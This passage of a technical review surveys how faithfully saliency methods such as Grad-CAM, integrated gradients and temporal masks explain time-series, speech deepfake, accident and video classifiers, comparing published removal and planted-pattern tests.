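Balestra, Li and Müller (2023), in *On the Consistency and Robustness of Saliency Explanations for Time Series Classification*, took windows of real recordings from five datasets and placed each one early, in the middle or late in a longer stretch of noise, alongside three features of pure noise. The saliency ranking within the recording should stay roughly the same when the recording moves. They measured the agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

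For integrated gradients on a set of heart recordings, τ was 0.954 for an LSTM, 0.315 for a transformer and 0.129 for a TCN. The LSTM's result looks excellent, but Balestra and colleagues attribute it to maps that put most of their saliency on the last time steps wherever the recording was. On electricity-demand data, the LSTM's maps from feature permutation had a τ of 0.936. Yet when the recording came early, only 4.1% of the cells it occupied were among the top-ranked ones. A map can be consistent and still highlight the wrong moments. (The published recall figures for middle and late placements are identical in every row, which suggests an error, so the early placement is the safer one to use.)

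In another test, they swapped the recording with a noise feature. The saliency should move with the recording, but τ for integrated gradients on the heart recordings was only 0.207 for the TCN and 0.415 for the transformer. They trained separate networks on the swapped and unswapped data, so differences between the networks may explain some of the disagreement. They also tested feature permutation and feature ablation, but not Grad-CAM or CAM.

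#### CAM on planted patterns

In their work on dCAM, Boniol and colleagues tested class activation maps by inserting short patterns into real recordings at known positions and measuring how well the maps recovered them. In their harder datasets, both classes contain the same kind of pattern in several sensors. In one class the patterns occur at different times, and in the other they occur at the same time in two sensors.

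No single pattern reveals the class here, because the network has to compare when the patterns occur. The correct map is also less obvious. When the patterns occur at different times, part of the evidence during each one is that the other sensors show nothing. A network could use that absence, but the answer key marks only the patterns, so the resulting saliency would count as an error.

### When overlap and removal disagree

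If a map highlights the planted evidence, removing the highlighted steps should damage the prediction. In a 2025 study with artificial series, Baer and colleagues tested whether scores for locating the evidence agree with scores for damaging the prediction. They planted a plateau, a bump, a wave or a rising slope in 150 steps of noise. The two classes had the same pattern but differed in either its height or its length, which made eight datasets. They trained two convolutional networks on each dataset and tested gradients, integrated gradients and occlusion, but not Grad-CAM. Accuracy was at least 90% in all but one case.

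The scores usually disagreed. Overlap was better for the class with the higher or longer pattern in seven of the eight datasets, while the removal test favoured the other class in six. Correlations between the two scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.291. These results come from a ResNet that had to distinguish a weak wave from a strong one:

| Saliency method | Class | Overlap | Removal, with zeros as the replacement |
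|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | weak wave | 0.170 | 0.778 |
| Integrated gradients | strong wave | 0.262 | −0.067 |
| Occlusion | weak wave | 0.308 | 0.561 |
| Occlusion | strong wave | 0.681 | 0.231 |

In both columns, a random map scores 0 and the maximum is 1. Integrated gradients did very well on the removal test for weak waves, but slightly worse than random for strong ones. Its overlap score was somewhat better on the strong waves.

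Either score can be misleading. Baer and colleagues acknowledge that their overlap score expects a map to cover the entire window, while a network may use only a few points, such as the edges of a plateau. The removal score has the problems described in the previous section, including replacement values that look like evidence for a class. Several combinations are possible:

| Overlap | Effect of removal | Possible reasons |
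|---|---|---|
| High | Large | The network uses the planted pattern and the map finds it |
| High | Small | The remaining steps are enough for the decision, or the replacement supports the same class |
| Low | Large | The network uses a small part of the pattern or an unplanned cue, or it reacts to the replacement |
| Low | Small | The map misses the evidence, or the removal test doesn't work for this class |

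A researcher can tell these apart by changing the series without consulting the map. If overlap is low and removal has a large effect, the researcher can replace everything outside the window with new noise to see whether the network depends on the background. If overlap is high and removal has little effect, the researcher can subtract the whole pattern to see whether the network depends on it.

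The gap between classes that Baer and colleagues found on FordB in their other 2025 study is harder to interpret. The FordB recordings have no planted evidence, so the removal scores alone can't show whether the maps or the removal test failed for the weaker class.

Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*, argue that both kinds of evaluation are limited and propose a score called AXE that uses neither. Their follow-up, *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026), focuses on models that make the same predictions in different ways. Suppose a bump at step 10 and a dip at step 40 both reveal the class, and one network uses the bump while another uses the dip. A map that highlights step 10 gets the same overlap score for both networks, although it is wrong for the one that uses the dip. That is a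 serious failure for an auditor, who needs the map to show which cue the network uses.

Similar work has begun on class activation maps for images. In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) made artificial images with known attributions to test which evaluation scores can be trusted. They also proposed a composite score that identifies faithful maps more reliably.

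### Planting a cue in video

The same design would work for Grad-CAM on video. A researcher could add a faint symbol to one random frame in half of the clips, train a network to detect it, and measure how far the peak of the time profile lies from that frame. Agreement with human annotations such as COIN's measures plausibility, so it can't replace this test.

Chance accuracy depends on how many time positions the layer has. For a 16-frame clip, a random peak would fall in the correct half 50% of the time if the layer has two positions, and on the correct frame about 6% of the time if it has 16.

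Success would show that Grad-CAM can locate a brief cue in that architecture, but not which frames matter to a detector trained on real forgeries. Such a detector may use evidence that is spread over many frames or depends on their order. Partly faked speech is closer to the real task, and the editor knows which words are synthetic.

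## What have tests on deepfake and accident detectors shown?

Most of the direct evidence comes from speech. In *What Does an Audio Deepfake Detector Focus on?*, Grinberg, Kumar and colleagues (2025) ran removal tests on the Grad-CAM time profiles of a deepfake speech detector. The profiles did only modestly better than expected from a random ranking. As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a comparable test on a video deepfake detector.

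### Removal tests on a speech detector

In the detector, Wav2Vec2-AASIST, convolutional layers turn the waveform into a sequence of short frames, a transformer combines information across the frames, and a classifier called AASIST computes the score. Grinberg and colleagues measured an equal error rate of 0.2% on ASVspoof 2019 and 10.8% on In-the-Wild, a dataset with more realistic recordings and newer fakes.

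One study compared Grad-CAM with three other methods. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP estimate Shapley values by comparing a recording with reference recordings. GATR, the researchers' own method, combines the transformer's attention maps with gradients.

One removal test replaced the highest-scoring 10% to 90% of time steps with noise and tracked the equal error rate, which should rise quickly if the map is good. The other test replaced the lowest-scoring time steps, which should leave the error rate low if the map is good. The researchers chose noise because the detector's training data already included noisy speech. The table gives the area under each error curve, with the difference between the two tests added.

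| Method | ASVspoof 2019: highest masked | Lowest masked | Difference | In-the-Wild: highest masked | Lowest masked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 9.89 | 7.14 | 2.75 | 32.78 | 26.48 | 6.30 |
| GradientSHAP | 24.22 | 6.72 | 17.50 | 42.41 | 18.16 | 24.25 |
| DeepSHAP | 15.44 | 10.64 | 4.80 | 39.80 | 23.28 | 16.52 |
| GATR | 14.56 | 2.22 | 12.34 | 25.75 | 12.74 | 13.01 |

Grinberg and colleagues don't report a result for a random ranking, but the difference for one should be close to zero. Grad-CAM had the smallest difference on both datasets, and GradientSHAP had the largest.

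GradientSHAP may have an advantage in the first test because it scores each of the thousands of waveform samples per second. Its top 10% can be scattered over the whole recording, so the noise affects every part of it. Grad-CAM's scores are much coarser, and masking its top 10% leaves long stretches intact. Scattered noise would also raise the error in the second test, so the difference between the two areas is a fairer measure than either area alone.

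Four other measures track how the detector's output changes when the waveform is multiplied by the map. GATR did best on most of them. On In-the-Wild, its score for keeping the predicted class was 0.938, against 0.736 for Grad-CAM. But this measure favours broad maps, because a map that gave every time step the maximum value would leave the recording unchanged and score a perfect 1.

Grad-CAM's weak results may come partly from the choice of layer. Grinberg and colleagues computed it at the last convolutional layer, before the transformer. Each feature there describes only a brief stretch of sound, which gives good time resolution but excludes anything the transformer computes by comparing distant moments. If a pause is suspicious only because of the speech around it, no feature at that layer represents the connection. The transformer affects the map only through the gradients, and the constant-slope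 assumption has to hold across both the transformer and AASIST.

The maps also show the evidence for each recording's true class, even when the detector chose the other one. When the detector accepted a fake as genuine, the map therefore shows the evidence for "fake" rather than the reason for the mistake.

### Speech or silence?

Grinberg and colleagues used a speech-detection program to label each time step as speech or non-speech, then averaged the saliency scores for each label over each dataset. On ASVspoof 2019, Grad-CAM gave speech higher scores than non-speech for both genuine and fake recordings, while DeepSHAP gave non-speech higher scores.

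With GATR, non-speech had the highest scores for genuine recordings on both datasets. For fakes, quiet speech ranked highest and non-speech lowest on ASVspoof 2019, while loud speech ranked highest and quiet speech lowest on In-the-Wild.

Part of the disagreement may come from the reference recordings. GradientSHAP multiplies gradients by the difference between the recording and a reference, which here was all zeros. This difference is close to zero during silence, so the method can assign silence almost no importance, even if the detector relies on it. DeepSHAP used 20 genuine recordings as its reference and doesn't have this limitation. A ranking of time steps by loudness would have been a useful control for GradientSHAP.

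Grinberg and colleagues conclude from the GATR maps that non-speech plays a major role when the detector accepts a recording as genuine, and they warn that an attacker could exploit this by adding noise or using a denoiser. Müller and colleagues' results from trimming silences make this plausible, but those results came from a different detector. Grinberg and colleagues did not test their conclusion by altering only the silences.

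They also looked at an earlier claim, based on 100 recordings, that the artefacts lie in prominent vowels. Across whole datasets, GATR ranked unstressed vowels highest for fakes on ASVspoof 2019 and all kinds of vowel about equally on In-the-Wild. A pattern that people see in a small random sample can therefore disappear on a larger set, whether or not the maps are faithful.

### Partly faked recordings

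Grinberg and colleagues used PartialSpoof, a dataset whose recordings mix labeled genuine and synthetic stretches, to check whether the maps highlighted the synthetic parts. The detector's equal error rate on this dataset was 6.6%.

| Method | Stretches with the higher average score | Mass accuracy | Rank accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | faked | 0.42 | 0.43 |
| GradientSHAP | genuine | 0.40 | 0.40 |
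| DeepSHAP | faked | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| GATR | faked | 0.44 | 0.51 |

The last two columns show that Grad-CAM favoured the faked stretches only slightly. The effect looks larger in the first column because Grinberg and colleagues express each average relative to the overall average and rescale it, which gives Grad-CAM 1.000 for faked stretches and −0.701 for genuine ones. These two values must cancel out when weighted by duration, so the faked stretches make up about 0.701/1.701, or 41%, of the total time. A flat map would therefore have a mass accuracy of about 0.41, and a random ranking would have a similar rank accuracy. Grad-CAM's 0.42 and 0.43 are barely higher than that, and only GATR's rank accuracy of 0.51 is clearly higher.

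GradientSHAP did best when the highest-scoring time steps were masked, yet on PartialSpoof it gave the faked stretches lower scores than the genuine ones. Its maps could still be right, because the labels mark what is synthetic and the detector may respond to something else, such as the joins or a contrast between neighbouring stretches. Replacing one faked stretch at a time with genuine speech, while keeping the joins, would help separate these possibilities.

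### Masking the cues that the profiles suggest

In *What Do Deepfake Speech Detectors Actually Hear?*, Staněk, Jirmusová and colleagues (2026) used time profiles to form hypotheses about which cues a detector uses, then altered those cues in the recordings. They studied three detectors that combine the speech model WavLM with different classifiers: AASIST, CA-MHFA and SLS. On the ASVspoof 5 dataset, their equal error rates were similar, between 3.98% and 5.26%.

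The profiles came from integrated gradients, with the average features of genuine speech as the reference. Three researchers listened to 100 recordings and described the sound at each profile's peak. AASIST's peaks tended to fall on silence and background noise, including silences that were unusually clean. CA-MHFA's tended to fall on brief speech sounds, especially ones like "s". SLS's profiles were more spread out, with peaks at word endings and unnatural cuts.

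Staněk and colleagues then altered the whole evaluation set in four ways. The table gives the equal error rate (EER) and the share of fakes accepted as genuine at the original threshold, both in percent.

| Alteration | AASIST: EER | Fakes accepted | CA-MHFA: EER | Fakes accepted | SLS: EER | Fakes accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.06 | 4.06 | 5.26 | 5.26 | 3.98 | 3.98 |
| Silence masked | 5.08 | 99.99 | 5.32 | 5.50 | 4.54 | 47.01 |
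| Loud speech sounds masked | 17.81 | 22.41 | 5.17 | 5.12 | 4.03 | 5.64 |
| 1,000–1,600 Hz weakened | 4.53 | 3.97 | 5.55 | 4.83 | 4.53 | 4.30 |
| Loudness differences reduced | 6.78 | 4.61 | 7.67 | 3.86 | 7.32 | 4.18 |

With silence masked, the speech deepfake detector AASIST accepted 99.99% of fakes as genuine, which Staněk and colleagues call catastrophic. But its equal error rate rose by only about one percentage point. Almost all scores had moved towards "genuine", and a new threshold would still have separated fakes from real speech nearly as well as before.

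Staněk and colleagues blended each silent frame with the average features of silence in genuine recordings, in a ratio of one to nine. This helps explain the shift, because the blending removes evidence of forgery and also adds evidence that the recording is genuine. The test confirms that AASIST's score depends heavily on silent frames and that CA-MHFA's hardly does, but it is much weaker evidence that AASIST needs silence to tell fake speech from genuine speech.

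The test on loud speech sounds went against the profiles. Replacing the loudest frames with an average of their neighbours raised AASIST's equal error rate to 17.81%, while CA-MHFA, which supposedly specialises in speech sounds, improved slightly. Staněk and colleagues suggest that AASIST treats the smoothing as a sign of forgery. If so, it should have accepted fewer fakes, but it accepted more than five times as many. They suggest that CA-MHFA relies instead on other consonants and word boundaries. Alternatively, the mask may have missed the detector's cues, since sounds like "s" are often quieter than vowels.

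Reducing the differences in loudness confirmed the listeners' observations more clearly. They had noticed that most confident errors involved heavily compressed audio, where the detectors seemed to mistake compression artefacts for synthesis. Reducing these differences imitates that flattened sound, and it made all three detectors reject more genuine recordings, between 8.38% and 11.93%.

None of these tests removes the highest-scoring frames of each recording. They check the researchers' interpretation of the profiles. A detector could depend on silence in general even if its profile often highlighted the wrong silent passages.

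### What other speech studies checked

Several recent studies interpret Grad-CAM maps of speech detectors without this kind of masking. In *Why Do You Say It Like That?*, Taylor, Panariello and colleagues (2026) averaged Grad-CAM scores over each phoneme, or speech sound, in ASVspoof 5. Their detector adds one convolutional block, average pooling and a linear layer to WavLM. With this design, Grad-CAM gives each position's exact contribution at the layer before pooling, apart from the ReLU. But WavLM's transformer has already mixed information from across the recording, so a position's contribution may not come from the sound at that moment.

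Taylor and colleagues checked the maps statistically. Scores for all 25 top-ranked phonemes differed between methods of faking speech, and the faking method explained up to 13.5% of the variation in a phoneme's score. The maps therefore vary systematically, but they would also do so if they followed a correlated property such as loudness. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that Grad-CAM doesn't establish causes, and they leave tests that remove phonemes to future work.

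They also report that peaks for "genuine" cluster near the boundaries between sounds, typically 10 to 15 milliseconds away, while peaks for "fake" fall further inside the sounds. WavLM's time positions are about 20 milliseconds apart, so 10 to 15 milliseconds is less than one step of the profile.

Tamiazzo, Milani and colleagues (2026) found in *Explainable-by-Design Audio Deepfake Detection via Wiener-Hopf Linear Prediction* that Grad-CAM often peaked in silences and at transitions between silence and speech. They contrast this with Grinberg and colleagues' results, where Grad-CAM highlighted speech, and suggest that the networks' different inputs may explain the difference. Their small network receives coefficients for predicting each audio sample from the previous 30, rather than the waveform itself. These coefficients may reveal whether a silence contains natural reverberation.

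Their network ends in global max pooling, which passes on only the highest value in each channel. The gradient is zero everywhere else in the channel, but Grad-CAM averages the gradient over the whole channel and applies that average to every position. The map can therefore highlight a silence that didn't affect the score because the channel's maximum was elsewhere.

Tamiazzo and colleagues did remove parts of the input, but they trained a new network each time. These are the equal error rates in percent:

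| Training and test data | ASVspoof 2019 | DiffSSD | FakeOrReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5.97 | 2.95 | 0.56 |
| Without voiced frames | 6.35 | 6.83 | 4.96 |
| Without silent frames | 29.91 | 5.46 | 17.38 |

The paper takes the averages as support for the Grad-CAM maps. But retraining, as in ROAR, shows which parts of the data contain useful information, not which parts the original network used. The averages also hide an exception on DiffSSD, where removing the voiced frames did more damage than removing the silent ones.

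*How Do Neural Spoofing Countermeasures Detect Partially Spoofed Audio?* (2024) used Grad-CAM to argue that detectors trained on partly faked speech focus on the joins between genuine and synthetic stretches. *WeDefense* (2026), a software toolkit for detecting fake audio, repeated the analysis and also found the highest scores at the joins. This makes a programming error less likely, but both results depend on Grad-CAM. Cutting up genuine recordings and rejoining the pieces would test the claim directly, because a detector that relies on joins should start classifying the rejoined recordings as fake.

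### Do better detectors have more faithful maps?

In *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, Biswas (2026) measured how the faithfulness of Grad-CAM maps varies with a detector's ability to recognise different kinds of fake. The maps cover single video frames, so the study tests where in a face the evidence lies but not when it appears in the video.

Ordinary deletion tests were misleading here because the detector's probabilities *saturate* (bunch up near 1) on fakes it recognises easily. Suppose that removing a patch of the face lowers the logit by 2. A "fake" probability of 0.999 then falls only to 0.993, while one of 0.6 falls to 0.17. The evidence in the patch is equally strong either way, but the deletion curve drops much faster when the detector is less confident, which makes the map look better. In an early version of the analysis, Biswas found that deletion curves ranked the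 kinds of fake in the opposite order to every other measure.

The replacement measure uses ranks:

1. Divide the frame into an 8 × 8 grid.
2. Record the Grad-CAM score of each of the 64 patches.
3. Remove one patch at a time and record how much the probability of "fake" changes.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the scores and the changes.

Squeezing all the changes into a narrow range preserves their order, so crowding near 1 no longer distorts the result. Biswas writes that this rules out the saturation problem by construction. That is true for the final conversion to a probability, but removing one patch at a time can still miss redundant evidence.

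Across 20 generators (the programs that made the fakes), the faithfulness score was higher when the detector was better at telling a generator's output from genuine frames (r = 0.94). Patches with high Grad-CAM scores tended to have larger effects for SimSwap and BlendFace, which the detector recognised well, but scores and effects were unrelated for PixArt and Wav2Lip, where it did no better than guessing. Maps are therefore least reliable for new kinds of fake, which an investigator might most want explained.

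The correlation only compares generators, so it doesn't show that the maps for easy fakes are accurate. Skill is also hard to separate from the detector's scores. Biswas reports that the average probability of "fake" correlated almost perfectly with skill (r = 0.993), so the detector usually gave low scores to the fakes it couldn't recognise. On those frames, the maps may be worse because they explain a class the detector rejected.

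The same measure would work for time profiles, with time positions in place of patches. A network with two time positions could score only 1 or −1 on each clip, so researchers would have to average over many clips.

The out-of-distribution objection also applies to grey or blurred patches on a face. To avoid it, Tsigos, Apostolidis and Mezaris changed the whole fake image almost invisibly until the detector classified it as real, then used pieces of that version instead of grey or blurred patches (*Improving the Perturbation-Based Explanation of Deepfake Detectors*, 2025).

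Tsigos and colleagues tested explanation methods that replace parts of a still image. Using replacements generated by an attack on the detector improved most of these methods, though not on every kind of fake. On one kind, attacking the three regions LIME ranked highest reduced the detector's accuracy to 5.6% when LIME used these replacements and to 19.7% when it used ordinary ones. The evaluation used the same kind of attack as the new replacements, which may have favoured them. The study did not test Grad-CAM.

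### Accident detectors and human gaze

The main evidence on accident detectors is a comparison of Grad-CAM maps with where people look. Karim and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 volunteers who watched 100 dashcam videos, half of which contained a crash. They compared the gaze positions in each frame with the network's Grad-CAM map for that frame. The score is the average map value at the places people looked, in standard deviations above the map's mean, so a map unrelated to gaze scores about 0.

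| Method | Crash videos | Other videos |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.50 |
| XGrad-CAM | 1.23 | 0.50 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 1.13 | 0.86 |
| Eigen-CAM | 0.10 | 0.04 |

Karim and colleagues conclude that Grad-CAM explains the network's decisions well, and they say its maps highlight pixels that causally affect those decisions. The gaze scores can't support that causal claim because they measure plausibility. Drivers mostly watch the road ahead, so even a fixed bright spot in the middle of the picture might have scored well. The study didn't include a fixed spot as a control or run a removal test.

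The comparison also doesn't test which moments led to an alarm, because it scores each frame's map separately. Timing matters because the network reportedly anticipated crashes an average of 4.57 seconds ahead in videos only five seconds long. That average seems too high, because the crashes begin at random points in the last two seconds. If those points are evenly spread, the average warning can't exceed about four seconds.

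Even a somewhat shorter warning time would mean that the network often raised the alarm within the first few frames. It may have been responding to dangerous traffic or to something present throughout the video, such as the image quality of the crash footage. Showing the network only the opening frames, with the vehicles masked, would help distinguish these explanations.

### Video deepfake detectors

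Removal tests are lacking for video deepfake detectors, so claims about which moments drive their decisions are largely unsupported. It is less clear whether anyone has run such tests on detectors of fully AI-generated video, but none are well known.

*Deepfake Detection in Social Media* (Rashidi, Ali and Rahman, 2026) names blinks and brief facial expressions as the most telling signs for its 3D convolutional detector. The ablations it lists vary pretraining, face tracking, clip length and an extra training objective, but none removes blinks from the videos. The network is an R3D-18, whose standard version has only two time positions in its last layer for a 16-frame clip, so a Grad-CAM profile from that layer could not isolate a blink. The sampled frames may also miss all or part of many blinks. If the 16 evenly spaced frames cover a whole video of four to six seconds, they are about a third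 of a second apart, and a blink can be shorter than that.

*Beyond Spatial Frequency* (2025) comes closer to a test of timing. Shuffling the 32 input frames of its detector reduced performance by 43.8%, so the detector depends on frame order. But shuffling also creates sudden jumps, which may cause some of the drop. The result also doesn't show that any particular moment is important.

*ExDDV* (Hondru, Hogea and colleagues, 2025) provides human annotations of video deepfakes. It contains 5,369 videos, including 4,369 fakes. Two annotators watched the fakes and clicked wherever they noticed an artefact, and the software stored the position and frame number of all 21,282 clicks. A researcher could compare a detector's time profile with the times of the clicks.

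The annotators agreed more on where an artefact appeared than on when. On 100 videos that both annotated, 79.6% of clicks matched within a window of 50 × 50 pixels, but only 54.7% matched within a window of about one second. With a four-second window, 84.5% matched in time, but the videos last 17.5 seconds on average and have about five clicks each, so many of those matches could be due to chance. People also take a moment to react, so a click would fall slightly after the artefact. The clicks are therefore too imprecise to judge a profile frame by frame. They also mark only what people can see, so a detector that used invisible compression traces would score badly against them even if its profile were faithful.

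Some video detectors don't need Grad-CAM to show which frames mattered. The networks in *Beyond Frame-Level Accuracy* (2026) score each frame separately, and the video's score is their average. Each frame therefore contributes its own score divided by the number of frames, and anyone can calculate exactly how the result would change without that frame. The paper uses Grad-CAM on these networks only to show which parts of a face support the score.

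## Which other methods show the frames a classifier used, and do they do better?

Most of the alternatives change the clip and measure how the classifier's output responds. They usually beat Grad-CAM in published tests, but only one of the studies below compares them with Grad-CAM solely on which frames they highlight, and that study's test is biased toward the method that won.

Some of the evidence in a video is in the order of its frames. A clip of a cup moving from left to right has the same frames when played backwards, but it shows the opposite action. A time profile can mark both the frame with the cup on the left and the one with it on the right as important, but it can't show that the decision depended on which came first.

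Mänttäri and colleagues measured how much frame order matters by reversing whole clips. On Something-Something v2, this cut the F1 score of I3D, a 3D convolutional network, from 0.43 to 0.09, and that of a convolutional LSTM from 0.23 to 0.05. (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.) On KTH, a dataset of six actions such as boxing and running, I3D's score fell only from 0.86 to 0.80 and the LSTM's from 0.84 to 0.78, probably because a single frame is often enough to identify those actions.

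### Freezing or reversing part of a clip

To find out which moments each network used, Mänttäri and colleagues learned a *temporal mask* for each clip. The mask has a number between 0 and 1 for every frame. Where it is close to 1, a copy of the previous frame replaces the original, so a run of masked frames becomes a still picture. Gradient descent adjusts the mask over 300 steps to minimise

λ₁ · (sum of the mask values) + λ₂ · (penalty for jumps between neighbouring values) + class score

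The first term keeps the mask short, the second keeps it in a few continuous blocks, and the third pushes it towards the frames that lower the score most when frozen.

They also reversed the masked frames instead of freezing them, which keeps the movement but changes its direction. In a clip of two objects passing each other, I3D's score was 0.999. Freezing the frames where the objects first pass lowered it to 0.002, and reversing them lowered it to 0.414. In a clip of someone clapping, freezing lowered the score from 0.999 to 0.026, but reversing had no effect, since a clap looks much the same forward and backward. A time profile could have the same peak in both cases.

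Over 1,575 clips from eleven Something-Something classes, the average mask covered 6.2 of 16 frames for I3D and 9.9 for the convolutional LSTM. Mänttäri and colleagues conclude that I3D responds to shorter events. They also found the LSTM relatively more sensitive to reversal.

The length of a mask depends on the penalties as well as the network. The LSTM's masks were often too short to bring its score down fully, so the real difference may be larger. In the clapping clip, freezing the frames in the LSTM's mask left its score at 0.997, so the network didn't need those frames. A mask is therefore only useful alongside the score it produces. The search also starts with a mask in the middle of the clip, and repeating it from another position would show whether the result depends on the starting point.

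The study used Grad-CAM only to describe which regions it highlighted within a frame. I3D averaged 1.6 bright patches per frame and the LSTM averaged 3.6. The researchers had both Grad-CAM maps and temporal masks for the same clips, but they didn't report whether the Grad-CAM curve peaked at the frames that affected the output when frozen.

### Shapley values for frames

In *Play Fair*, Price and Damen score each frame by its Shapley value, which is the average gain from adding that frame to sets of the others. If v(S) is the class score when the network receives only the frames in S, the value of frame i in a clip of n frames is

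φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ [average of v(S and i) − v(S) over all sets S of k other frames], for k = 0 to n − 1

This handles redundancy better than removing one frame at a time, because some of the sets leave out the frame's near-duplicates. But it still can't distinguish the "either" detector from the "both" detector, the two toy detectors from the section on removal tests. Only frames 2 and 3 affect their scores, so the calculation for frame 2 has two cases:

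| Frames already present | Gain from adding frame 2, "either" detector | Gain from adding frame 2, "both" detector |
|---|---|---|
| Not frame 3 | 1 | 0 |
| Frame 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Frame 3 also gets 0.5 and the other frames get 0, so both detectors have the profile (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0).

Scoring pairs of frames separates them. The interaction between frames 2 and 3 is

v(2 and 3) − v(2 alone) − v(3 alone) + v(neither)

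This is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1 for the "either" detector and 1 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 1 for the "both" detector. A negative value means the frames can replace each other, and a positive value means they work together. The explanation is more complicated, since a 16-frame clip has 120 pairs.

Exact Shapley values for 16 frames require the scores of 65,536 sets of frames, so in practice researchers score only a sample of the sets. Wijayasingha tested a sampled version on four networks, filling the gaps with copies of other frames. In insertion tests, its results were within 0.003 of a random order on every network, which is surprisingly poor for a method based on adding frames. Too few samples might explain this, because the differences between near-duplicate frames are small and easily lost in sampling noise. The result doesn't apply directly to *Play Fair*, whose model accepts shorter clips and needs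 no copies.

### Searching for frames that are enough

Wijayasingha's search method, described earlier and published in October 2026, returns small sets of sufficient frames instead of a score for each frame.

If blank frames replace the masked ones, the search distinguishes the two toy detectors. It finds two sets, {2} and {3}, for the "either" detector and one set, {2, 3}, for the "both" detector. But Wijayasingha fills gaps with copies of the remaining frames. Keeping only frame 2 then puts a copy of the event in every position, so the "both" detector outputs 1 and frame 2 seems to be enough by itself. With this rule, the search can report sets that are too small for any classifier that needs an event to last.

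The order in which the search removes frames also gives a ranking. The table adds its insertion areas, and those of integrated gradients, to the earlier ones for Grad-CAM and a random order. Higher is better:

| Network | Frame-subset search | Grad-CAM | Integrated gradients | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MC3-18 | 0.764 | 0.737 | 0.709 | 0.657 |
| R3D-18 | 0.699 | 0.543 | 0.597 | 0.556 |
| V-JEPA 2 | 0.783 | 0.511 | 0.591 | 0.572 |
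| TimeSformer | 0.657 | 0.410 | 0.477 | 0.460 |

The search won on all four networks, but the insertion test strongly favored it. The search builds its ranking by choosing partial clips with the highest possible class probability, and the test scores partial clips by that same probability, so a loss would have been surprising. Wijayasingha reports no deletion test, which would have matched the search less closely. The comparison still shows that small sets of frames can support the prediction and that Grad-CAM often ranks those frames too low.

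A second comparison kept only the first set from the search, or the same number of top-ranked Grad-CAM frames. On MC3-18, the class probability rose by an average of 41% with the search and 29% with Grad-CAM, relative to the full clip. On R3D-18, it rose by 26% with the search but fell by 25% with Grad-CAM, slightly worse than the 21% fall for random frames. So Grad-CAM can be nearly as good as a direct search on one network and useless on another. (The published figures for the two Something-Something networks are identical, which suggests a copying error.)

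When a probability loss of 10% was tolerated, MC3-18 needed an average of only 1.1 of 16 frames on UCF101, and its accuracy fell from 85% to 84%. It can therefore recognise most of these actions from a still picture. TimeSformer needed 2.8 of its eight frames on Something-Something v2, where motion matters more.

Wijayasingha also suggests that networks with more separate sets perform better. V-JEPA 2 averaged 3.6 sets and was 67% accurate, while TimeSformer averaged 1.9 sets and was 48% accurate. But V-JEPA 2 receives 16 frames and TimeSformer receives eight, so V-JEPA 2 can have twice as many sets regardless of its quality.

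The method is most convincing as a way to investigate mistakes. V-JEPA 2 classified a clip of someone pretending to put an object into a backpack as "stuffing something into something". The sets supporting that answer came mainly from early in the clip, before the person took the object back out. When Wijayasingha kept only a set that supported the correct class, including the frame where the object comes out, the probability of that class rose from 0.09 to 0.91. The network could therefore recognise the pretence, but the rest of the clip had outweighed that evidence.

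### Separate masks for where and when

Another approach is to learn a mask over both space and time. STEP (spatio-temporal extremal perturbation), which Li and colleagues published in 2021, blurs everything outside the mask and adjusts the mask to keep the class score high. It also limits the mask's size and encourages it to change smoothly from frame to frame. Because STEP produces a single mask, readers can't tell from a bright region whether the network needed the object's appearance or its movement at that moment.

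Vasu and colleagues, in a paper from November 2026, learn an *appearance mask* for pixels and a *time mask* with one value per frame. Their main experiments use classifiers with separate outputs for a verb, such as "put down", and a noun, such as "plate". The method works as follows:

1. Blur the pixels outside the appearance mask.
2. Replace every frame whose time-mask value is 0.5 or less with a copy of the nearest kept frame.
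3. Run the classifier and record the probabilities of the original verb and noun.
4. Adjust both masks to raise those probabilities, with a penalty for exceeding a size limit and another for highlighting pixels in discarded frames.
5. Repeat this 500 times.

In a clip the network classified as "pour water", the time mask kept two of eight frames, both showing a hand working a tap above a pot.

The verb should shape the time mask and the noun should shape the appearance mask, but the separation is incomplete. At the end of the search, the noun typically influenced the time mask 1.23 times as strongly as the verb did. The time mask may therefore include a frame because that frame shows the plate clearly.

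The table shows the results for TSM, a network that exchanges some features between neighbouring frames. Lower deletion areas are better. EGTEA Gaze+ and EPIC-Kitchens-55 are datasets of kitchen activities filmed from the viewpoint of the person doing them. Vasu and colleagues added a time mask to STEP so they could compare the two methods on whole frames.

| Dataset | Method | Frames kept | Deletion area for frames | Predictions preserved by the kept frames |
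|---|---|---|---|---|
| EGTEA Gaze+ | Separate masks | 37.9% | 0.25 | 99% |
| | STEP with a time mask | 81.8% | 0.79 | 96% |
| EPIC-Kitchens-55 | Separate masks | 24.5% | 0.21 | 98% |
| | STEP with a time mask | 89.8% | 0.62 | 65% |
| Something-Something v2 | Separate masks | 22.1% | 0.11 | 13% |
| | STEP with a time mask | 86.7% | 0.44 | 93% |

The results on the kitchen datasets are strong because a minority of frames preserved almost every prediction, and removing those frames greatly disrupted the predictions. On Something-Something v2, the deletion area is the best in the table, but the kept frames preserved only 13% of predictions. These masks kept fewer than two of eight frames on average, and a clip rebuilt from one frame is a still picture that can't show which way something moves.

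The low deletion area on that dataset may also be misleading. The test starts from a clip that the appearance mask has already blurred, and this mask kept only 22.8% of the pixels, versus 79.3% for STEP. The class score may therefore have been low before the test removed any frames. Vasu and colleagues warn that a low deletion area alone is not evidence of a good explanation, because in some settings it came from a time mask that had collapsed to almost nothing. They also say that insertion tends to reward larger masks.

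Something-Something classifiers have no separate verb output, so the method instead rewards a time mask that follows the amount of movement in the video. In a test on 50 clips, dropping this reward cut the share of preserved predictions from 46.5% to 17.5%. But the reward also makes the mask partly reflect when things move, whether or not the classifier used that movement.

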